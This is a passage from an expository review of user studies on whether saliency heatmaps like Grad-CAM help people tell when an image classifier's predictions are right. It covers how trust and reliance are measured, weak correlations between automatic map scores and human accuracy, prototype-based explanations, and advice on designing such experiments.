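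Few studies separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it comes with. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did so with 27 people who solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer and levelled off when they saw explanations, but their confidence rose only after the explanations. This is consistent with explanations producing unearned confidence. However, the puzzles weren't photographs, and people may also become more confident by thinking about a problem for longer.

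In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people diagnose a knee X-ray and rate their confidence, then see the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a Grad-CAM map, and decide again. This design can identify everyone who switches from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. However, it can't show how much the map contributed, because people see the map and the AI's diagnosis at the same time.

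Asking people how much they trust a classifier doesn't by itself show whether a heatmap helps them judge its predictions, because high trust is only desirable when the prediction is right. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated their agreement with "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". Measuring how often people accept correct predictions is also not enough. *EPIC* (2025), which presents a method that explains predictions with example parts, reports that users accepted 63.7% of correct ImageNet predictions with its own explanations, and lists 70.8% for Grad-CAM. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 100%, so this figure has to be read together with the one for wrong predictions.

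### Automatic scores and benefit to people

An easily computed score that predicted how much a map helps people would make many of these experiments unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues tested three common scores that measure how well a map matches a box around the object. For 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset, they compared the scores with people's accuracy on the same photographs.

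For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game, and 0.15 for a score that counts a map as correct if its box overlaps the true one by more than half. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. All the other correlations, including those for dogs, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

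The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than this, because only about two people judged each combination of photograph and map. The accuracy for a single photograph is therefore very rough, and such noise lowers a correlation. But other studies found similar results. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the fit of a heatmap and people's confidence in the prediction. Colin and colleagues found a weak relationship between usefulness and deletion scores, which may even have been negative. Even a faithful map can leave a person unable to choose between two breeds, as the earlier example shows.

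### Showing what the breeds look like

Photographs of the possible classes can supply some of the missing information. In a follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues, six machine-learning researchers who saw similar training photographs judged 76.7% of ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 68.0% for five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The groups were tiny, but the main study found a difference in the same direction.

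Photographs of only the predicted breed can mislead people, as the dog results showed. *PCNN* (2023) instead shows the nearest photographs from several of the classifier's most likely classes. In a test with birds, this raised the share of labels that people correctly judged as right or wrong from 54.6% to 64.6%. For the Gordon setter, the user would see white chests in one row of photographs and tan ones in another, and could compare both with the dog.

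Heatmaps can also help people learn such differences. Müller found that showing people heatmaps as feedback while they learned to distinguish similar categories consistently improved their accuracy in later tests. People are also told the right name for each picture during training, so when a map directs them to the chest, they can work out which colour belongs to which breed.

Someone who plans to add heatmaps to a pet classifier can test their effect on users by showing two groups the same photographs, labels and confidence scores, and showing only one group the maps. The tester should report acceptance rates for right and wrong labels separately, because a single accuracy figure depends on how many labels in the test are wrong. Testing whether people can predict the classifier's answers requires a different design. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which uses graphs of measurements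 over time, gives people 20 practice questions with the AI's answers as feedback, then 20 without. It also varies how well the highlighted part matches the true evidence, from 100% down to 55%, which helps separate the effect of bad maps from people's difficulty in using good ones.

Such tests need many answers. With 300 answers per group, a difference of less than about eight percentage points between the two acceptance rates could easily be due to chance. If each person answers many questions, even larger differences could be due to chance.
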